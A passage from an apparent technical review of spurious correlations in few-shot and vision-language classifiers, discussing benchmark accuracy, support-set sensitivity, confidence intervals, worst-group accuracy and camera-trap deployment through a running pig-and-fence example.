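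The ranking covers only the 37 features, and a new feature can be ranked only after someone has trained it against others. When two features were nearly equal, about 40% of fine-tuning runs learned neither and gave the same answer to almost everything. A language model wrote most of the passages, and AI tools did much of the experimental work, with no detailed review of the code. The researcher thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%.

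The link to prompts is even weaker. With the correlated examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the ranking over 32 pairs correlated at about 0.63 with the ranking from fine-tuning. But the margins were about six times smaller, and the model was so small that it could barely learn from a prompt.

Real fine-tuning data rarely contain a perfect correlation. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compared three common fine-tuning methods with a spurious feature in 10% or 90% of the data. The models often, but not always, did worse at 90%, and no method was best in every case. Models can also keep relying on such correlations after training. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* found that models learn to associate sentence structures with subject areas, and that this association can override the meaning of a prompt.

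### Backgrounds in zero-shot image classification

In zero-shot use, a model classifies pictures from the class names alone. CLIP, for instance, picks the class name whose text features best match the picture. Because the prompt contains no labelled examples, any reliance on the background must come from earlier training.

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. Because the birds were pasted onto their backgrounds and CLIP had never trained on Waterbirds, most of the difference probably comes from associations between birds and places in CLIP's 400 million captioned training pictures.

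CounterAnimal, a benchmark from 2024, uses natural photographs instead. It sorts pictures of animals into a "common" set with usual backgrounds and a "counter" set with unusual ones. According to *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), every CLIP model in the original comparison scored more than 5 points lower on the counter set. Background cannot be the whole explanation, because the gaps of two models hardly changed, staying at about 10 and 6 points, when the paper's own method separated the object from its surroundings before classifying it.

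*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) goes further and attributes the accuracy drops on CounterAnimal mainly to viewpoint, animal size and confusion between similar species. FewSTAB has the same weakness. Two independent criticisms make CounterAnimal poor evidence of how large the background effect is, but the separate Waterbirds result still shows that the effect exists.

*From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP is more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, and that larger versions do better. It also found more than 220 failures, some caused by words with two meanings or by text in the image.

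### SpuriVerse and the effect of warnings

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests newer vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. The researchers started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly on existing benchmarks. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out 194 errors that a spurious feature seemed to explain, such as an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. For each error, an image generator made ten pictures with the feature and ten without it. The researchers kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower with the feature present.

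The table shows six of the 15 models tested. Random guessing would score 40.7%.

| Model | Original questions | Generated pictures with the feature | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |

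All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original questions. GPT-4o was bound to, since the set consists of questions it got wrong, and models with similar training may well make similar mistakes. The generated pictures are better evidence, but selection affects them too. A model that was right half the time on both sets of ten would show a 30-point gap by chance in about 13% of cases, and at least one of three independent models would do so in about 35%. Since 64% of the cases passed, many of the correlations must be real, but probably not all. Backgrounds are also only one of several categories, the largest of which, at 37%, covers errors in which the model bases its answer on the most conspicuous object.

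Yang and colleagues then tried two changes to the prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped a little. Warning the model about spurious features and asking it to describe them before answering helped more. Accuracy on the generated pictures rose from 42.9% to 58.1% for GPT-4o, from 29.8% to 52.5% for Llama 3.2 11B, and from 41.8% to 56.9% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, while accuracy on ordinary questions changed by no more than 2 points. Yang and colleagues are unimpressed because the scores remain low, but the change adds only a sentence or two to the prompt, and the warning does not have to name the specific spurious feature.

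Fine-tuning helped more. After training on generated pictures for some of the correlations, Qwen2.5-VL 7B answered 78.4% of the original questions about other correlations correctly, up from 35.2%. However, the test set had only about 25 questions, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14%. Yang and colleagues think that models depend on shortcuts for part of their normal performance. The model may also have learned a new shortcut. The obvious answer was wrong in every training picture, so the model could have learned to avoid obvious answers, which would be a bad rule for almost all other pictures.

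## What accuracy on a fixed benchmark shows

A benchmark score is an average over test pictures, and the pig rule and the fence rule may give the same answer on most of them. Those pictures can't show which rule the classifier uses. If so, a classifier that uses the fence rule can still score well.

### Accuracy on matching and conflicting pictures

Let ρ be the share of test pictures that are matching, so that the fence agrees with the label. Then

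accuracy = ρ × (accuracy on matching pictures) + (1 − ρ) × (accuracy on conflicting pictures)

Suppose half of the test pictures show pigs, and fences appear behind 95% of the pigs and in 5% of the other pictures. Then ρ is 0.95. A fence detector gets every matching picture right and every conflicting picture wrong, so it scores 95%. A pig detector that gets 7% of pictures wrong, whatever the background, scores 93%, so anyone choosing between the two by this test would pick the fence detector.

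| Test | ρ | Fence detector | Pig detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the support pictures | 0.95 | 95% | 93% |
| Slightly weaker correlation | 0.94 | 94% | 93% |
| Fences unrelated to pigs | 0.50 | 50% | 93% |
| Correlation reversed | 0.05 | 5% | 93% |

The fence detector's score always equals ρ, so a test puts these two classifiers in the right order only if ρ is below 0.93.

If 95% of the benchmark's pictures are matching (ρ = 0.95), an overall score of 95% is compatible with any accuracy on the conflicting pictures. A classifier can reach that score by getting every matching picture right and every conflicting picture wrong, or by getting every conflicting picture right and 94.7% of the matching ones. Higher scores are more informative, because an overall accuracy of A requires an accuracy of at least (A − ρ)/(1 − ρ) on the conflicting pictures. With ρ = 0.95, a score of 98%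 guarantees at least 60% on those pictures, and a score of 99% guarantees at least 80%. Calculating this minimum requires knowing ρ, which means labelling the fences. If ρ were 0.98, a classifier could score 98% while getting every conflicting picture wrong.

Trained models show the same pattern. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which shape was the core feature and colour the spurious one. As the share of training examples whose colour matched the label rose from 50% to 98%, an ordinary learner's training accuracy rose towards 99%, while its accuracy with the colours reversed fell towards 14%. A rule that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. At the 98% setting, colour alone would have scored 2% on the reversed test, so the learner still made some use of shape.

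*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports a similar result for software that finds buses and trucks in pictures. When the correlation between colour and class rose from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but a standard detection score for trucks on an unbiased test fell by 21%.

### Five conflicting pictures in a hundred

With ρ = 0.95, a test of 100 pictures contains about five conflicting ones. If a classifier's true accuracy on conflicting pictures is p, it gets all five right with probability p⁵, which equals 5% when p is 0.55. A perfect score on the five therefore shows only that this accuracy is at least 55%, at the 95% confidence level. With one mistake, the lower bound drops to 34%.

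A larger test from the same source narrows the margin of error but does not remove the confusion between pigs and fences. With 100 pictures, the fence detector's 95% and the pig detector's 93% have margins of about 4 and 5 points, so the result is effectively a tie. With 10,000 pictures, the margins shrink to about 0.4 and 0.5 points, and the fence detector clearly scores higher. The extra pictures become useful only when the 500 or so that show a pig or a fence, but not both, are scored separately. The fence detector gets none of those right, and the pig detector gets about 465.

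Deliberately looking for conflicting pictures takes much less work. If a classifier gets 29 out of 29 right, its accuracy on such pictures is at least 90% at the same confidence level. A random sample would need about 580 pictures to include 29 conflicting ones. If the source has none, as when every pig comes from one fenced farm, no random sample is large enough.

### How much depends on the support set

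These calculations treat the classifier as fixed, but in few-shot learning each support set produces a different classifier. A benchmark averages accuracy over thousands of these classifiers, while a farmer who labels ten photographs gets only one. An average of 80% could mean that every support set gives about 80%, or that four in five give 95% and the rest give 20%.

Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data*, searched for the best and worst support sets. For each five-way task, they set aside 400 candidate pictures and 200 query pictures per class. To find the worst set, they started with a random one, tried every candidate for the first class, kept the one that gave the lowest query accuracy, and moved on to the next class. In one task with a single example per class, the starting set gave 73.5% accuracy. This fell to 53.8% after they chose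 the worst snail picture, 37% after the worst red pepper, and 2.9% after all five classes.

The table shows their averages for miniImageNet. MetaOptNet-SVM fits a maximum-margin classifier to the support features.

| Method | Examples per class | Worst set found | Random sets | Best set found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | 1 | 4.7% | 53.4% | 76.5% |
| Prototypical network | 5 | 9.5% | 70.6% | 85.3% |
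| Prototypical network | 10 | 15.4% | 75.9% | 87.3% |
| MetaOptNet-SVM | 1 | 4.8% | 59.0% | 80.4% |
| MetaOptNet-SVM | 5 | 9.5% | 75.5% | 85.4% |
| MetaOptNet-SVM | 10 | 15.9% | 80.2% | 90.6% |

The abstract gives an overall accuracy range of 4% to 95%, and the results support this. The most striking example, 6.3% against 94.6% for the same method, compares support sets from two different tasks, so part of the difference may come from the classes. The table is better evidence because it averages the extremes over many tasks.

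These results are extremes. With 400 candidates for each of five classes, there are about ten trillion possible one-example support sets, and the search used the query labels to find bad ones. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that such sets are not prevalent. But most of the pictures in them were ordinary and correctly labelled, so someone looking through a set would probably not notice the problem.

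An accuracy of 5% is also far below the 20% expected from guessing, so the classifiers must have been making systematic mistakes. The backbone's features were adequate, since a linear classifier trained on all 400 candidates per class reached 94.3% in the task where the worst support set gave 2.9%. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the failures to classes that are too spread out for single examples to represent them. They did not test whether backgrounds were responsible, so the results show how much the choice of examples matters without showing how much of that effect comes from backgrounds.

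Training MetaOptNet-SVM on the worst support sets instead of random ones raised its worst accuracy on base classes from 9.7% to 93.5% on CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of very small images. Its worst accuracy on novel classes went from 5.3% to 5.0%. A method can therefore become robust to the choice of examples for classes it has trained on and remain just as sensitive for new ones.

### What few-shot confidence intervals cover

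Few-shot papers usually report an average with a margin of error below one point, which seems to conflict with such large differences between support sets. The margin describes something else. If A is the average accuracy over T tasks and σ is the standard deviation of accuracy from task to task, the usual 95% interval is

A ± 1.96 σ/√T

Researchers can make the margin of error as small as they like by generating more tasks from the same pictures. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, call this a closed interval, which covers the results to expect from new tasks drawn from the same dataset. An open interval covers the results to expect with new pictures from the same underlying source, and they estimate it by using each picture at most once.

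The difference between the intervals with and without reuse is large for small datasets. The test set of DTD, a collection of textures, has 840 pictures. A five-way task with five support and 15 query pictures per class uses 100 of them, so 600 tasks use each picture about 71 times on average. Without reuse, there are enough pictures for about eight tasks. A linear classifier on CLIP features scored 79.6% ± 0.5 with reuse and 84.0% ± 4.5 without. On Quickdraw, a collection of 7.7 million drawings, the interval was narrower without reuse because there were enough drawings for far more than 600 tasks.

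Open intervals are often too wide to separate two methods. Lafargue and colleagues recommend paired tests, in which both methods face the same tasks and the researcher analyses the difference in accuracy on each. The variance of the difference between accuracies A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Hard tasks tend to be hard for both methods, so testing both on the same tasks removes much of the noise from the comparison. In one comparison, the two methods' accuracies had a correlation of 0.675 across tasks. If their variances were equal, pairing would shrink the margin of error on the difference by about 43% compared with using separate tasks for each method. Of 135 comparisons across nine datasets, 57 were conclusive with open intervals and 94 with paired tests.

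In one comparison, on pictures of traffic signs, the usual method favoured a fine-tuned network called DINO over CLIP with a prototype classifier, but the paired test favoured CLIP. Lafargue and colleagues take this to mean that the dataset happens to favour one method. This explanation is doubtful, because both analyses used pictures from that dataset. The average accuracy of the fine-tuned DINO also fell from 84.2% to 74.9% when the researchers stopped reusing pictures, a drop much larger than either margin of error. The two procedures may have produced different mixes of classes.

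Open confidence intervals rely on the assumption that new pictures come from the same source as the test pictures. If all the test pigs come from fenced farms, the interval gives a range for the model's accuracy on other pigs from fenced farms.

### When familiar and shifted accuracy rise together

There is serious evidence that ordinary accuracy is a better guide than the pig example suggests. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and compared their accuracy on familiar data (from the same source as the training pictures) with their accuracy on shifted data (from a different source).

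Accuracy was usually lower on the shifted data, but models that did better on one test generally did better on the other. The relationship was close to a straight line when accuracy was plotted on a scale stretched near 0% and 100%. R², which equals 1 when all the points lie exactly on the line, was 0.996 for 219 models on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test and 0.984 for satellite pictures from later years. For pictures from camera traps absent from the training data, it was 0.88 for pre-trained networks and 0.54 for networks trained from scratch.

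Models that did better on familiar data usually did not do worse on shifted data, which suggests that their improvements did not come mostly from learning shortcuts. The small changes in ranking on FewSTAB's conflicting tasks support the same conclusion. Accuracy on familiar data is therefore useful evidence for choosing between ordinary classifiers.

Benchmark accuracy is less useful for judging whether the chosen classifier is good enough. Even when its relationship to accuracy on new data is a straight line that preserves the order of the models, all of them can lose 20 points. The study also trained on far more images than a support set contains, since even its smallest subsets of CIFAR-10 held about 500.

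A shift can leave the ranking unchanged even when one model relies entirely on a shortcut. If ρ falls from 0.95 to 0.94, the fence detector is still more accurate than the pig detector, by 94% to 93%. If ρ falls to 0.90, the pig detector is more accurate. A straight line could therefore mean that the models don't use shortcuts, or that the shift was too mild for the shortcuts to reduce accuracy much.

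Miller and colleagues found exceptions themselves. On Camelyon17, where the classifier has to detect tumours in tissue samples, models with 95% accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% on samples from a new hospital.

### Cases in which better familiar accuracy is a bad sign

*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) shows that this relationship can be reversed on Camelyon17. The researchers froze the features of ten backbones and trained 1,000 linear classifiers on them, varying the random starting point and length of training. For nearly every backbone, classifiers with higher accuracy at familiar hospitals tended to have lower accuracy at the new one. The pattern was easy to miss because the differences in familiar accuracy were small. It became much clearer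 when the researchers trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features, an approach similar to DivDis.

They also explain why earlier studies did not find this. When they kept only the classifiers trained for the full ten passes and plotted all ten backbones together, the downward trends disappeared. Comparing many network designs does not solve the problem, because different designs often prefer the same features.

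Teney and colleagues found that familiar and shifted accuracy were inversely related to some extent on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. Stopping training when familiar accuracy peaked gave a different model from stopping when shifted accuracy peaked. They trained small classifiers on frozen features, as is usual in few-shot learning, but with much more data than a support set provides. The study shows that a trade-off can occur in real data, but not how often it does.

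*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative, even without shortcuts.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the leading benchmarks with straight lines do not test for shortcuts, because they do not include a shift that makes spurious features harmful. It derives the conditions under which a shift would reveal a model's reliance on such features, and shows that the straight line disappears when these conditions hold. In the pig example, lowering ρ to 0.50 would meet these conditions, but lowering it only to 0.94 would not.

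This argument is a good reply to anyone who takes the straight line as proof that models don't use shortcuts. It is weaker as a criticism of the benchmarks, because a straight line would also appear if the models were using the right features. If the shifts people encounter in practice are usually mild, a benchmark of mild shifts is a fair test of ordinary use.

### Failures hidden in the average

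A shifted test can also contain both harmless and harmful shifts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of test pictures on which the models most accurate on familiar data do worst. Their method, OODSelect, starts with a table of which pictures each of several hundred or several thousand models classified correctly. It then searches for a subset of a given size on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their accuracy on familiar data. The researchers checked each subset with models that they had not used to choose it.

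For the camera-trap pictures from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, the correlation at a new location was 0.89 overall but −0.77 on a subset of about 1,000 pictures (16% of the total). The pictures outside this subset resembled the training data. One example is a bobcat in the middle of the picture in daylight. The subset included infrared pictures and pictures of partly hidden bobcats. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall but −0.60 on a subset containing 77% of the pictures.

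Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified pictures had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect had not simply found pictures that are difficult in general. The subsets it found varied greatly in size. On PACS, which tests whether models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons can recognise sketches, only about 6% of the pictures formed a subset with a clearly negative correlation.

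A test can show a strong positive correlation overall and a negative one on 77% of its pictures, because a correlation measures how consistent a relationship is, not how large. If a better model loses 2 points on 77% of the pictures and gains 15 on the rest, it gains about 1.9 points overall. The chest X-ray result therefore shows only that good models may do somewhat worse than other models on most patients, not that they fail badly on them. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* makes the stronger claim that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second.

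The search also selects the subsets for the same property that the researchers then report. Testing the subsets on other models reduces this concern, but those models had similar designs and the same training data. A negative correlation also doesn't identify the feature responsible. The preprint says that the overall positive correlation is often an artefact of averaging. The published abstract says only that it can be, which fits the evidence better.

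### Camera traps after deployment

Wildlife monitoring is a practical check on benchmark scores because conservation groups use trained classifiers on cameras that contributed no training pictures. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) cites a test on Parks Canada pictures in which the best of six networks scored 95.6% at the training locations and 68.7% at new ones, which makes its error rate about seven times as high at the new locations. Background is one likely reason, but new cameras also differ in angle, lighting and the animals that walk past.

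Accuracy can vary widely even among new locations. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its African wildlife model reached 89% accuracy in the forest interior, 73% on riverbanks and 62% at the edge of a park. The new version, which can identify 64 kinds of animal instead of 35, reached 86% at the park edge, while accuracy in the forest interior did not change. Much of the earlier loss at the park edge may therefore have come from animals missing from the list of possible answers, rather than from the open background.

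Some developers now state what their scores do not cover. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) reports strong results for a 31-class model in Britain, but warns that such models "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals". The paper describes the model as a starting point for new sites and cameras rather than a finished tool.

*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) goes further by testing on three public datasets that contributed nothing to the model's training. It also handles the margin of error better than most few-shot benchmarks do. Because pictures from one camera share a background, the researchers resampled whole camera sites instead of single pictures to calculate their intervals. One dataset did not identify the sites, so they resampled sequences of pictures there. For the pigs, this would mean resampling farms. A test with 1,000 pictures from four farms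 would have a wide interval because four farms are a small sample.

### Visual benchmarks that models pass without the picture

Vision-language models can get a good score on a visual benchmark without seeing the pictures. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested leading models on six benchmarks, three of general visual understanding and three of medical or scientific images. The models often described a missing picture and reasoned from the description as if they could see it. The study defines a mirage score:

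mirage score = accuracy without pictures / accuracy with pictures

On every benchmark, every model reached more than half of its accuracy with pictures when the pictures were removed, so every mirage score was above one half. The shortcut here is the text of the question rather than the background of a picture. For example, a question about an animal on a pig farm may reveal the answer.

Lucky guesses also count towards the mirage score. Suppose a multiple-choice test has four options, and a model scores 45% with pictures and guesses at random without them. Its accuracy without pictures is 25%, its gain from the pictures is 20 points, and its mirage score is 0.56, even though it uses no shortcut. The score is much more worrying when accuracy without pictures is well above chance.

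A model that can answer without the picture may still use the picture when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the image, but treats the comparison only as indirect evidence, because an answer alone doesn't show how the model reached it. So a high score without pictures is stronger evidence of a flaw in the benchmark than of a flaw in the model. Running a benchmark once without pictures takes little effort and can expose a flawed benchmark, but it can't detect a classifier that relies on the fence in the picture instead of the pig.

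### What to report besides average accuracy

A report on a few-shot classifier should include the spread of its results across support sets, its accuracy by group, its accuracy when the correlation is reversed, and a description of how the pictures were collected. Each can reveal failures that don't show up in the average, though each also misses some.

Papers should report average accuracy alongside a measure of its spread, such as the results for the worst tenth of randomly drawn support sets. The spread shows how much accuracy depends on which support set is drawn, which neither the average nor its margin of error does. But if all the support sets come from the same fenced farm, the model may learn the fence from each one, and the spread will then be small even though the model has learned the wrong feature.

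A useful report on the pigs gives at least the accuracy for each of the four groups. Methods can rank differently on worst-group accuracy than on average accuracy. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) lists Waterbirds results for Just Train Twice and group DRO, a method that minimises the error on the worst group. Just Train Twice has higher average accuracy (93.3% against 92.7%) but lower worst-group accuracy (86.7% against 90.7%).

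Group accuracy is unreliable when the groups are small. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used validation sets with only two examples in each minority group for most of its datasets. Validation group accuracy considerably overestimated accuracy on the final test, and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings. A classifier that is right half the time on a group will get both examples right a quarter of the time, so a search through many settings will almost certainly find some that look perfect. Reports of group accuracy should therefore include the number of pictures in each group.

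Group accuracy also requires somebody to label the fences. Researchers have tried to find conflicting examples automatically by looking at a model's mistakes. Garg and colleagues calculate how well this should work when a model predicts the spurious feature instead of the class, except in a share ε of cases. The share of its mistakes that are conflicting examples is then

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

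With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this is about 72%, although conflicting examples make up only 5% of the data. If ρ is 1, it is zero because there are no conflicting examples.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) looks for memorised examples instead. After training, the method slightly alters each training picture and checks whether the model's answer changes. Answers that depend on memorised details tend to change, while answers based on a shared rule, such as the fence rule, tend to stay the same. Rebalancing the training data using the examples found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for true group labels. Both approaches may also pick out blurred or mislabelled pictures, so a person still has to check what they find.

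FewSTAB, MetaCoCo and SpurAudio show several ways to build tests that reverse the correlation. In the pig example, the test should include fenced sheep as well as unfenced pigs, because a classifier that answers "pig" to everything would pass a test of unfenced pigs alone. A drop in accuracy may still have another cause, such as smaller or partly hidden animals. A reversed test also covers only the features its makers chose to reverse.

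The most serious weakness of group accuracy and reversed tests is that they can miss a spurious feature nobody labeled. Suppose mud appears in 95% of the pig pictures and 5% of the others, whether or not there is a fence. A classifier that detects only mud scores 95% on fenced pigs, unfenced pigs, fenced sheep and pictures with neither a pig nor a fence. Its worst-group accuracy is therefore 95%, higher than the pig detector's 93%, and it also scores 95% when the fence correlation is reversed. On farms where mud is unrelated to pigs, it scores 50%. Yang and colleagues point out that the standard benchmarks for spurious correlations are built on the assumption that their makers already know the groups and features.

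A report should give the number of farms, cameras and photographers, the dates the pictures were taken, and the rules for choosing them. It should also say whether the support and test pictures share any of these. The best use of this information is to keep whole farms out of the training and support sets and test the model on those farms. If the model relies on mud that is peculiar to the original farms, its accuracy will fall on the new ones, even if nobody has labelled the mud.

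Testing a model on new farms requires labelled pictures from those farms. Several methods are designed to predict accuracy from unlabelled pictures, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current ones fail on datasets whose groups have strong spurious correlations. Even with labels, testing on a new farm cannot reveal that a model relies on a feature that accompanies pigs there too. If every farm in the collection keeps its pigs in mud and its sheep on grass, a model that detects mud instead of pigs will pass the test on all of them.
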